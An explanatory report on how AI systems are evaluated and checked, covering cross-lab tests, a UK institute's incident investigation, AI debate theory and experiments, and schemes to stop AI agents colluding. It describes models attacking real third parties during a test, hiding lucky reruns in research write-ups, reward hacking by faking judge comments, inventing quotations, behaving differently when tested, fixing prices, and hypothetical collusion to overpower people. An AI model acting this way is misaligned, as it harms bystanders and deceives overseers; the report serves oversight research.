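The hardest claim to check is that a model has no harmful tendencies. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) explains that capability tests measure what a model can do, while alignment tests must establish what it will do when it has the chance to misbehave. A model that recognises it is being tested may behave better than it would elsewhere.

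Access usually comes with limits on what the evaluator may publish. A developer can make confidentiality a condition of seeing the evidence, whereas an author can't stop a journal's editor from rejecting a paper. METR disclosed in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required the right to approve the text. An evaluator with only a customer's account can write more freely but knows less. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators the same access as employees. Even so, outsiders at most laboratories can warn or publish but can't stop a release, as Rosenbacke and colleagues observe.

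### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

Competing developers have the expertise to check one another's models and a reason to look hard for flaws. In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on models the other had already released, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. Both published their findings in August.

OpenAI reported that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused far less often but gave more wrong answers. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with harmful requests. It also found that o3 behaved at least as well overall as Anthropic's models, and that every model from either company except o3 had some tendency to flatter users.

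Both companies published findings that made their own products look worse, which is a good reason to take the results seriously. Each company also examined the other's models with tests that the other hadn't designed. This matters because a developer may train its models, even unintentionally, to do well on its own tests.

However, the arrangement lacked most of what makes a referee institution work. The companies chose the models and the tests, and no outsider judged which criticisms were right or required either company to respond. The models were already on sale, so the findings came too late to affect their release. Each company knew the other was about to publish a report on it, so both had a reason to be polite. Either company could also withdraw. Shortly before the reports appeared, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing OpenAI of breaking the terms of service,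 but said it would still allow safety testing.

### The UK institute's report and Anthropic's reply

A public evaluator doesn't depend on a competitor's goodwill in the same way. In July 2026, during a UK AISI test of hacking skills, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people and organisations that had no part in the test. UK AISI ran the challenge 122 times with several models and found 19 unauthorised actions across ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

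UK AISI published an incident report on 4 August. On 23 October it published a fuller investigation, and Anthropic published its own analysis the same day. The paired publication resembles how some journals print a criticism beside the author's reply.

UK AISI had designed the test and might prefer to blame the model, while Anthropic had made the model and might prefer to blame the test. Anthropic could cite how the test was set up. According to its *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which was its normal practice at the time but no longer is. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute also said it hadn't told the models to avoid the internet. But Anthropic didn't use these facts to excuse its model, and called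 the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

The main uncertainty in August was whether the model had understood that its targets were real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) investigated this by rebuilding the test as a simulation and running it again. The model often decided that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid reasons. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

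The targets in the rebuilt test were simulated, so a model that concluded they weren't real was right. The researchers therefore had to judge whether its reasons were sound, which is harder than checking whether its answer was correct. Their comparison with the model's own direct answers partly avoids this problem because it shows that the model's stated view of the harm didn't reliably stop it from acting. They advise other evaluators to treat bad conduct in a test as important evidence even when the model seems to think nothing is real.

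UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that newer Claude models attacked less often in the rebuilt test but also said more often that they were being tested. The institute and Anthropic still disagree over whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Users need to know which, because only better training would make the models safer outside tests. Researchers could vary how realistic the scenario is and see whether the attack rate changes. If newer models behave well only when the test is obvious, awareness is the likelier explanation.

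No referee will rule on this disagreement, but each side has published enough for other researchers to see what it is about. The exchange was slow, and by October Anthropic had released a successor, Mythos 5.1, which it hadn't submitted to the institute, as Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*.

### When AI does the research

AI agents can now produce research papers, so reviewers have begun to examine their work. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI tested whether models can invent a new way of training AI. They gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each on specialised AI chips and compared the results with a human-devised method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15 per cent after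 allowing for how much it slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

Both write-ups made the work look better than it was. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a higher score. Fable 5 described the repeats in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its write-up entirely. Owen and Bye aren't sure whether this was deliberate cheating or confusion. They found the problem because they had the models' notes and experimental records. A conference reviewer with only the finished paper would probably have missed it, just as reviewers missed Schön's invented data.

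GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had probably seen the human paper in training, scored higher by partly rebuilding the paper's method. Astra didn't credit the paper, even though it had searched the starting code for the method's name.

Kirgis and colleagues used a stricter kind of review. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use. The original papers' authors then reviewed the agents' papers as if for a conference. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, and rejected both. One reviewer objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and then concluded that no useful signal existed.

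The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, with almost no human help, but their judgement was poor. They tested their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave them up within hours, and settled for weaker ones. The agents also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections the human experts later made. One agent's own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, but the agents responded mainly by adding caveats. When one outside AI reviewer was more generous than the rest, both agents gave its opinion too much weight, in the way that a bank before 2008 could favour the most generous rating agency.

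Unlike Owen and Bye, Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. This may be because the models in Epoch AI's test had a score to beat, so lucky runs helped them, while the agents in the Kirgis study had to write a convincing paper. This is a guess, since the two tests also used different models.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders may have been harsh, because they knew that AI had written the papers and had already answered the same questions in their own way. But they had also spent months on the problem, which few conference reviewers have. Kirgis and colleagues avoided ordinary blind review partly because a developer could submit many AI-written papers and announce only the one that was accepted. The results also can't show whether AI reviewers are any good, because a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right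 about both papers.

### Törnberg's seven principles

AI-written work is already adding to the load on conferences, and AI agents could come to write papers much faster than human volunteers can review them. Törnberg's seven principles are meant for a research community of agents, and his journal, MoltJournal, follows some of them.

| Principle | What it would mean for AI researchers | Built into MoltJournal? |
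|---|---|---|
| Shared work | Whoever runs an agent earns the right to submit papers by reviewing others | Yes |
| Accountable authority | Editors keep their powers by performing well, and authors can appeal | Yes |
| Separate functions | Reviewers judge whether a finding is sound apart from whether it is important | Yes |
| Independent views | Reviewers come from different operators and, where possible, different families of models | Yes |
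| Criticism and correction | Replications and challenges earn rewards, and the record shows which claims still stand | Yes |
| Human direction | People set the goals and acceptable risks, and agents choose the methods | No |
| Learning | Researchers compare rules by experiment and revise them | No |

Törnberg hasn't yet reported results for any of the seven. Five are working rules in a journal he designed and runs, and the other two are proposals.

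Evidence from human science gives some support to judging a paper's soundness separately from its importance. The NeurIPS reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than at ranking strong ones, so a journal that judged only soundness might make less arbitrary decisions. It would also have room for replications and negative results, which journals often reject as uninteresting.

The rule about independent views addresses correlated error, a mistake that several checkers share because they have the same training, data or interests. Ten copies of one model may all approve a paper for the same bad reason, and then the other nine approvals add almost nothing to the first. MoltJournal records which model produced each contribution, so readers can at least see when this might have happened.

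The rule about shared work is easier to abuse. In Törnberg's scheme, reviewers earn credits, which they spend to submit papers. An operator could collect credits by producing shallow reviews in bulk, or two operators could approve each other's papers. Törnberg suggests having other reviewers check the reviews, but they could cheat in the same way. MoltJournal holds the people or organisations behind the agents responsible, because an agent with a bad reputation could come back under another name.

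Törnberg calls for experiments with matched groups of agents, which are more promising than the journal alone. Researchers could plant errors in papers, give the papers to each group, and count how many errors it found. The NeurIPS organisers could measure only whether two committees agreed, because nobody knew which papers deserved to be accepted. Researchers could also run the same agents again under a different rule.

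## Can a judge decide between parties more capable than itself?

Researchers can test reviewers by planting errors in a paper, because the researchers know what the errors are. When AI systems work on problems that no person could solve, whoever judges their work will know less than the systems do.

A weaker judge can decide well if checking a claim is much easier than producing it. For example, anyone can check a finished sudoku in a few minutes, however long it took to solve. A weaker judge can also decide well if one party reliably exposes the other's errors in terms the judge can follow. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) illustrates this with the board game Go. A novice can't tell whether a champion program has made a good move. But if another copy of the program plays the best replies it can find, the novice only has to count the score at the end.

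### Proof checkers as referees

Mathematics is the clearest case of easy checking. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that tests whether each step of a proof written in a formal language follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules. The verdict depends on a small core of the program, called the kernel, not on who wrote the proof or how persuasive it sounds.

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture made by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant in 1979. The conjecture concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. If the top row is a, b and the bottom row is c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both formulas multiply one number from each row, never using a column twice, and add or subtract the results for every choice of numbers. A table with 20 rows has more than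 two quintillion choices. Mathematicians have long known a shortcut for the determinant. The new proofs show that no comparable shortcut using only additions and multiplications exists for the permanent.

*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's proof includes about 73,000 lines of Lean. OpenAI's followed within four hours and has 440,000 lines, according to *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Few people could check that much by hand. If a competitor had accused either company of hiding a gap in its proof, Lean could have settled the dispute.

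People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intend. Suppose somebody wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but accidentally defines "prime" to include every odd number. The proof is then easy, and Lean will accept it. In August, OpenAI published ten other AI-written results with Lean proofs. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) observes that such a proof moves trust from the model to Lean's kernel, but that a person must still read the formal statement and decide whether it is the question that matters. Checking the statement is much less work than reading the whole proof, but it requires somebody who knows the subject.

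Passing Lean's check also doesn't mean anybody understands the result. When Anthropic released its proof, no human mathematician had checked it. Mathematicians value proofs partly for ideas they can use elsewhere, and a yes-or-no verdict contains none. A regulator might not mind, since it mainly needs to know whether a claim is true. But a proof checker can't settle most disputes about AI, because nobody knows how to write "this model is safe to release" as a formal statement.

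### How AI debate works

AI debate is meant for claims that have no formal proof and that the judge can't check directly. In the version that Irving and colleagues proposed, it has four steps:

1. Two AI systems see the same question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A judge reads the exchange and picks the winner.
4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

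The debaters are usually copies of one model, which learns by arguing against itself. The goal is a model that, once trained, can answer questions honestly without a debate.

Suppose a judge has ten minutes to decide whether a 500-page contract lets a supplier raise its prices this year. The first debater says yes and quotes a clause on page 80 that allows increases with 30 days' notice. The second says no, because a schedule on page 430 suspends that clause until 2028. The first replies that the schedule covers only customers who signed before March. The second points to the signature page, which is dated 9 February. The judge checks the date and rules for the second debater, having read four short passages instead of 500 pages.

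This works only if the debaters compete rather than cooperate, and if the second debater knows about page 430. If it had missed the schedule, the judge would have ruled for the wrong side. The judge must also be able to look up the passages, or a debater could invent them. Irving and colleagues base their hopes on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and say that only experiments can show where this is true.

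### What the theory proves

The theory describes the judge as a computer limited to polynomial time, which means the time it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If the question doubles in length, the work might take four or eight times as long, but it doesn't double with every letter added.

Working alone, such a judge can settle the problems in a class called P. With one adviser, who presents an answer and the evidence for it, the judge can settle the problems in NP, whose answers are easy to check once somebody has found them. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) describes P = NP as the claim that everything that is efficient to verify is also efficient to compute. Nobody has proved or disproved this claim, but most experts think it is false.

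With two debaters, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, as Irving and colleagues showed. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs an enormous amount of time. It includes all of NP and, most experts believe, much more. Call the debaters Alice and Bob. In a debate with one statement each, Alice wins on question q if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

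which means that she can make some statement x such that, whatever reply y Bob gives, the judge H rules for her. Each further round adds another "there is a statement" or "whatever the reply", and a polynomial number of rounds is enough to reach all of PSPACE.

Irving and colleagues give the example of counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She must then say how many are in each half. If she correctly says 15 for the numbers up to 50, she has to claim 11 for the rest, which is one too many, and Bob points to that half. She splits it again, and Bob again picks the part with the extra prime. After about seven splits, Alice has to claim that a single number, such as 91, is prime. The judge finds that 91 is 7 times 13 and rules for Bob. A dispute over the number of primes up to a trillion would take about 40 splits.

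The judge doesn't have to read much either. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues proved in *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) that for any problem debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. In one of their methods, one debater writes out every step of a calculation and the other points to a step that is wrong. If the calculation has about a million simple steps, the judge reads 23 bits, 20 to identify that step and three to check it.

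The 2018 theorem assumes that Alice and Bob play optimally with unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which half contains the lie. It also assumes that the judge applies its rule without error. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real models to solve everything in PSPACE.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Real debaters have limited computing power, so a dishonest one can build an argument whose flaw is too hard to find. Suppose Alice argues that a large program is safe by making 100 claims, one for each part. Bob has good reason to think that one claim is false, but neither he nor Alice can tell which. If the rules make Bob attack a single claim, he will probably choose a true one and lose.

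*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by changing Bob's task. Bob, now the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true. Alice, the prover, picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low. They then debate that claim in the same way until they reach a claim the judge can check.

In the example, Bob could give every claim a 99 per cent chance of being true. Alice can't reliably show that any of these figures is wrong, because she doesn't know where the flaw is either. But if her conclusion depends on all 100 claims, and they are independent, the chance that all are true is only 37 per cent. Bob can therefore defeat the argument without finding its flaw. The paper proves that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with a similar amount of computing.

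But Alice can lose even when she is right. A sound argument with 100 essential steps may fail because Bob has a small doubt about each. To be sure of winning, she needs a "stable" argument, one whose conclusion holds under small changes in the probabilities. She can sometimes get one by adding overlapping evidence, such as several tests of the same part of the program. If no stable argument exists, the procedure rejects her claim even if it is true. This mistake errs on the side of caution when she is arguing that a system is safe, but it is dangerous when she is warning that the system is unsafe.

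An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by the definition of stability. Three researchers who are now co-authors found and corrected the error.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models with this procedure on questions about long passages, but the models learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or stopped giving useful information. They conclude that the theory's incentives don't reliably carry over into training. However, both debaters started from a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, so the experiment can't show whether more capable models would also fail.

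### Experiments before 2026

Researchers usually compare debate with two simpler arrangements. In one, the judge answers alone. In the other, called consultancy, a single model argues for an answer, which is wrong half the time in many experiments. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in the same position as a judge in a consultancy. It adds that people in earlier consultancy experiments often made mistakes because the model had obscured the relevant evidence.

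Early experiments gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In the 2018 paper, the judge was a simple program recognising a handwritten digit from six pixels, and debate raised its accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about passages that the debaters could read but the judge couldn't. AI judges were 75.6 per cent accurate with debate, compared with 92.5 per cent for an expert judge with access to the text. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, whereas making a lone consultant more persuasive made them less accurate. This is good evidence that an opponent makes persuasion less dangerous.

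Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Debate beat consultancy on all of them when the consultant had to argue for a randomly chosen answer. Debate also beat a judge working alone when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, but the results were mixed when the judge could see everything. Some of the earlier gains may therefore have come from debaters quoting useful passages rather than from helping the judge follow reasoning that was too hard for it.

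*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested how well people judged factual claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many already had strong opinions. Debate improved their accuracy by 6.9 per cent, while consultancy reduced it by 1.3 per cent. AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were 78.5 per cent accurate, compared with 70.1 per cent for the people.

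### When debate helps a judge who can see everything

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested a judge on 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles. The judge saw the whole problem and a stronger model's answer, and had to say whether the answer was correct after hearing from either the model that wrote it alone or both that model and a critic.

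The critic helped in three of the five pairs of models tested. With Claude Opus 4.6 debating and Opus 4.5 judging, for example, the judge's score rose by 15.7 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Judges in these pairs usually improved mainly by rejecting wrong answers they would otherwise have accepted. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting a wrong answer, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's objections instead of checking them. Elasky and colleagues therefore suggest testing two things before relying on debate: whether the critic is better than the judge, and whether the judge will check what the critic says. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but the explanation makes sense, because a judge can't learn much from a critic that knows no more than it does.

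*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared people with AI judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known facts about ten scientific and technological subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The judge chose between two statements before and after reading the debate, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

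| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma are statistically significant. The researchers arranged for about half of the people to start with a false belief about the subject, so their accuracy before the debate should have been near 50 per cent. Other groups of people started at between 50 and 52 per cent, so part of the improvement from 41.3 per cent may only reflect an unusually poor start. Even the 57.6 per cent they reached after the debate is a poor score for a referee. Most of the AI judges already knew the right answer, so they had less to learn from a debate, which could still mislead them. A lone consultant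 didn't help a separate group of people, whose accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

Groups did better than individuals. When the researchers combined several people's votes and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it. Individual judgments made with at least 85 per cent confidence were right 75 per cent of the time, but only 28 per cent of judgments were that confident. A judge who could decline to rule when unsure would make fewer mistakes but leave most disputes unsettled.

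Wrong answers could also be more persuasive than right ones. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges discuss a debate after reading it. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5 per cent of the time and a wrong one 8.6 per cent of the time. On panels of different models, they gave up a correct answer 11.1 per cent of the time and a wrong one 27.8 per cent. This supports Törnberg's rule that reviewers should come from different model families.

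### Training a model against a critic

The experiments with Elasky's and Carro's judges did not train the models further. Debate is supposed to improve models through training, but that training could also teach them to fool the judge. An earlier study, Arnesen, Rein and Michael's *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), found that training models to debate raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points.

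Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve difficult mathematics problems. The solver earned a reward for convincing a less capable model, which acted as judge. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results. They compared a solver working alone with one facing a critic, which earned a reward for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong.

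The lone solver learned to cheat by inserting comments written as if they came from the judge or the critic. By 60 per cent of the way through training, it did this in almost every solution. The judge's own responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

With a critic, the solver's best accuracy was 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without one. A solver trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap. Accuracy with a critic also stayed near its peak as training continued. This matters more than the gain in accuracy, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so doesn't know when to stop training.

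The critic exploited the judge too. In early trials it won almost every debate by writing at length, because the judge favoured long critiques. The researchers had to limit it to 150 words, which leaves little room to explain a subtle mistake. They also told it to confirm correct solutions, but its reward depended on making the solver lose, so it learned to nitpick instead.

When the judge was weaker, the critic invented quotations and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply to the critic made the judge more reliable. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from replies, but their critics weren't trained to win, so there may have been less bluffing for replies to expose.

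In a further test, Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to reward the critic for leading the judge to the right verdict. The critic could learn to recognise wrong solutions, but it was slow to learn to convince the judge. A capable and honest party can therefore lose if it can't explain an error in terms the judge accepts.

### Claims that are hard to check at any level

A debate has to end with something the judge can check, such as the date on a contract or whether 91 is prime. Irving and colleagues note that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if the coin is never revealed.

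A judge can't check a forecast against the outcome until the forecast's date arrives. Suppose two AI systems disagree about whether releasing a model will cause a major cyberattack within a year. One might show that the other has counted the same past incident twice, and the judge can check that. But after correcting all such mistakes, the systems may still disagree about the future. A judge can learn whom to trust by scoring many forecasts against what happened, but major catastrophes are too rare for that.

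Waiting doesn't help settle disputes about values. Debaters can establish that a monitoring system would prevent some crimes and record millions of private conversations, but no further fact settles how much privacy is worth. The judge has to choose, so its authority to do so matters as much as its skill. Kenton and colleagues tested debate only on mathematics, and warn that an AI judge may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from flattery and merely plausible ones when no objective answer exists.

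Claims about how a model will behave are hard to judge because the evidence comes from its past behaviour. Debaters could search test records for signs of deception more thoroughly than any person. But a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and it may have a flaw that no test has triggered. Both debaters might be unaware of such a flaw, just as neither Alice nor Bob knew which of the 100 claims was false. An estimator could reasonably refuse to accept that the model is safe, but this wouldn't show that it is dangerous, and somebody would still have to decide whether to release it.

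Judges who review expert agencies deal with this kind of uncertainty by asking narrower questions, such as whether the agency considered the relevant evidence. A referee for AI could likewise ask whether the developer ran the tests it promised, whether monitoring stayed on, and whether the developer can withdraw the model quickly. The referee can check all three, but a developer could pass all three checks and still release a model that later causes harm.

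## Will rival AI systems really check each other?

A judge who can't find the flaw in an argument depends on the other debater to find it and point it out. Any plan to have AI systems police one another depends on the same thing, and it works only if the systems meet three requirements:

1. **Separate interests.** A system gains by exposing another's misconduct, or at least doesn't lose by it.
2. **Separate errors.** The systems don't all overlook the same faults.
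3. **A lasting identity with something to lose.** Others can recognise a system that has cheated before, and cheating costs it something.

Two accountants at rival firms meet all three conditions without anyone planning it. They have different employers, they were trained by different people, and each could lose their licence.

AI systems don't so easily meet the conditions that let rivals check each other in markets, courts and peer review. A developer can run a thousand copies of one model, all with the same goals from training. A copy that reports another may even harm itself, because the developer may respond by withdrawing the whole model. Copies also share blind spots, and models from different developers may share some too, since they learn from much of the same public text.

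A lasting identity is also hard to secure because, as Törnberg warns, an operator can replace an agent that has a bad reputation. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) says that agents enter a market with "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to".

### Fifty informers and three checkers

Suppose fifty AI agents know about a conspiracy, and each has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody reports it is

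0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08

or 8 per cent. The conspiracy will probably come out, even though each agent will probably keep quiet. But if the fifty are copies that all choose alike, they make only one decision between them, and the conspiracy stays secret 95 per cent of the time. Fifty agents made up of ten copies each of five models would make five decisions, which leaves a 77 per cent chance of silence. The number of agents matters much less than the number of different decisions.

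The same problem affects checkers who are trying their best. If three checkers each miss 20 per cent of faults, and their misses are independent, all three miss the same fault only 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But if half of each checker's misses come from a shared blind spot, that blind spot hides 10 per cent of all faults from all three. They rarely all miss the same fault outside it, so together they miss about 10 per cent. Adding more checkers with the same blind spot hardly helps, since ten of them would still miss one fault in ten, while ten independent checkers would miss about one in ten million.

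Current agents can behave very similarly. When Anthropic set 30 copies of a model to work on a computer game at once, 18 gave their version of the code the same name. In a repeated game that rewarded cooperation, the agents all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more because they will have different histories and instructions.

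Designers can make copies of a model choose differently. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents made separate choices that determined how many of eight jobs their group completed. Groups of OpenAI's Sol model completed 6.0 jobs on average. The average rose to 7.25 when the researchers gave each agent a different number, but fell to 5.1 when all nine agents got the same number. Different numbers also helped groups of Google's Gemini, though a Claude Haiku model made the same choice whatever number it received.

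A private number might therefore prevent a uniform decision to keep quiet. But it can't reveal a fault that the model is unable to see, so developers need different models to get independent errors. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson advises developers always to monitor agents with a different model, ideally from a different family. Developers can measure how much this helps by planting faults and counting how often two checkers miss the same one. If two independent checkers each miss 20 per cent of the faults, about 4 per cent should get past both. With the shared blind spot in the example, about 11 per cent would.

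An agent that knows something the others don't still has to persuade them. Anthropic had groups of four agents make a choice, such as whom to hire. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and facts that only one agent knew favoured the right one. Over 400 trials per model, groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, and groups of other models 17 to 36 per cent. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

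### Registering AI agents

Brin's scheme is meant to give AI systems both an identity and separate interests. In his WIRED essay, he proposed that each highly capable AI should register and keep an essential part of itself, its "soul kernel", in one identifiable piece of hardware. People and other AI systems could then refuse to deal with an AI that couldn't prove who it was. AI systems would also earn rewards for reporting one another's misconduct. Commenting on Anthropic's study, Brin added "incentives" and "accountability" to the researchers' list of what agents lack.

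How the reward for a correct report compares with the penalty for a false one matters more than the size of the reward. Suppose an AI gains 100 hours of computing time for a correct report and loses 50 for a false one. It then gains on average by reporting whenever it is more than one-third sure, so the referee will receive many false accusations. If it loses 900 hours for a false report, it gains on average only when it is more than 90 per cent sure, and an AI with a reasonable suspicion will not report it. Both examples assume that the AI wants computing time and that the referee usually rules correctly.

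Hadfield also wants to register AI agents, but her starting point is the courts. She considers an agent whose owner has told it to turn $100,000 into $1 million by selling goods online. It might sign contracts, hire people and set prices on its own for months. A supplier it cheats can't sue without knowing who is responsible for the agent. Companies have long avoided this problem by registering a name and an address where anyone can deliver legal papers.

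Under her proposal, each agent would be registered under a public, traceable identity. If lawmakers make users or developers liable for what agents do, the register would name the person or company to sue. If they instead let agents own property and be sued, the register would record each agent's assets, and the agent would need enough money or insurance to pay a judgment. Businesses would have to check this register, as they would her register of models, so cancelling an agent's registration would destroy most of its commercial value.

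One advantage of Hadfield's version is that the law can punish a person or company even if the agent cares about nothing. But it is less effective against an agent that steals what it needs and never signs a contract. Both schemes also need a rule for dealing with an offender's copies. If the authorities shut down only the agent that cheated, its operator can start another, but if they shut down every copy, the copies have a strong reason not to report one another.

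### Drexler's case that designers can prevent collusion

AI systems with separate interests may still gain more by colluding than by exposing each other. Eric Drexler argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that designers can make such collusion a losing strategy, even for selfish systems far more capable than people. He lists six conditions that help collusion and the opposite conditions that disrupt it.

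| Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion |
|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems |
| Succeeds even if some refuse to join | Fails if anyone refuses |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories and opposed goals |
| Free communication | Few, limited channels |
| Repeated decisions that others can see | Single decisions that others can't easily see |
| Everyone knows the conditions above | Systems don't share that knowledge |

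Drexler thinks developers have ordinary reasons to prefer the conditions on the right. A government that wants a flood barrier would get better designs by having several systems compete, and it would catch more mistakes by having different critics look for flaws. None of the systems needs to talk freely to the others or remember earlier projects. A system that hid a dangerous flaw in its design would need every critic to keep quiet, without being able to coordinate with them. Drexler's argument covers systems that answer questions and propose plans for people to choose among, but not agents that trade and communicate freely.

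His conditions are in tension with Brin's scheme. Brin wants AI systems to recognise one another so that cheats get a bad reputation, but a cartel's members also need to recognise one another to reward loyalty and punish informers. As a compromise, the referee could keep each system's record but hide the systems' identities from one another, much as some journals hide authors and reviewers from each other.

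### Yudkowsky's objection, and the replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long warned that superhuman AI could cause human extinction, disputed this in an online exchange with Drexler. Suppose twenty systems, all much more intelligent than people, would each do better if they all cooperated than if they all betrayed one another. Yudkowsky thinks it is hubris to expect a human arrangement to make them choose betrayal. Each system could model the others' reasoning, then cooperate with those it expected to cooperate in return. People couldn't model the systems nearly as well, so the systems would leave them out of the bargain.

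The systems wouldn't need similar goals to collude. Suppose two AI systems each want control of the world, and people are about to switch both off. If they do nothing, neither gets what it wants. If they overpower people together and then toss a coin for control, each has a 50 per cent chance of getting everything it wants, so both prefer the coin toss. Only systems with exactly opposite goals would have no reason to make such a bargain, and Yudkowsky doubts that current training methods can set goals that precisely.

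Drexler replied that dismissing a promising approach would take something closer to a theorem than general remarks about intelligent entities. Yudkowsky didn't expect a proof either way. He accepted that people might be able to use weaker systems without those systems cooperating against them, but asked what use they would be once somebody built stronger ones. Drexler proposed having the weaker systems design and test defences first, so that a stronger system could achieve little, whatever it planned. Yudkowsky also objected that systems built to catch one another's deceptions must learn to think about deception.

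Another participant pointed out that a conspirator risks a great deal by keeping quiet. If one of the twenty tells the truth, people will shut down the others and may spare the informer. Each system that keeps quiet must therefore trust the other nineteen to do the same. If it is 95 per cent sure of each, and they decide independently, the chance that all nineteen keep quiet is 38 per cent. If the nineteen are copies that choose alike, the chance is 95 per cent.

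The disagreement therefore depends partly on how well the systems can predict one another, and they will probably get better at this as they become more capable. Drexler's argument is stronger for systems near today's level that work on separate questions. Nobody can yet test either argument on systems far beyond human ability, but experiments can show how hard it is to maintain the conditions that disrupt collusion.

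### Rivals that make peace

Anthropic tested whether AI agents would collude by having three to eight of them sell the same product. They all paid the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When they could exchange private messages, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

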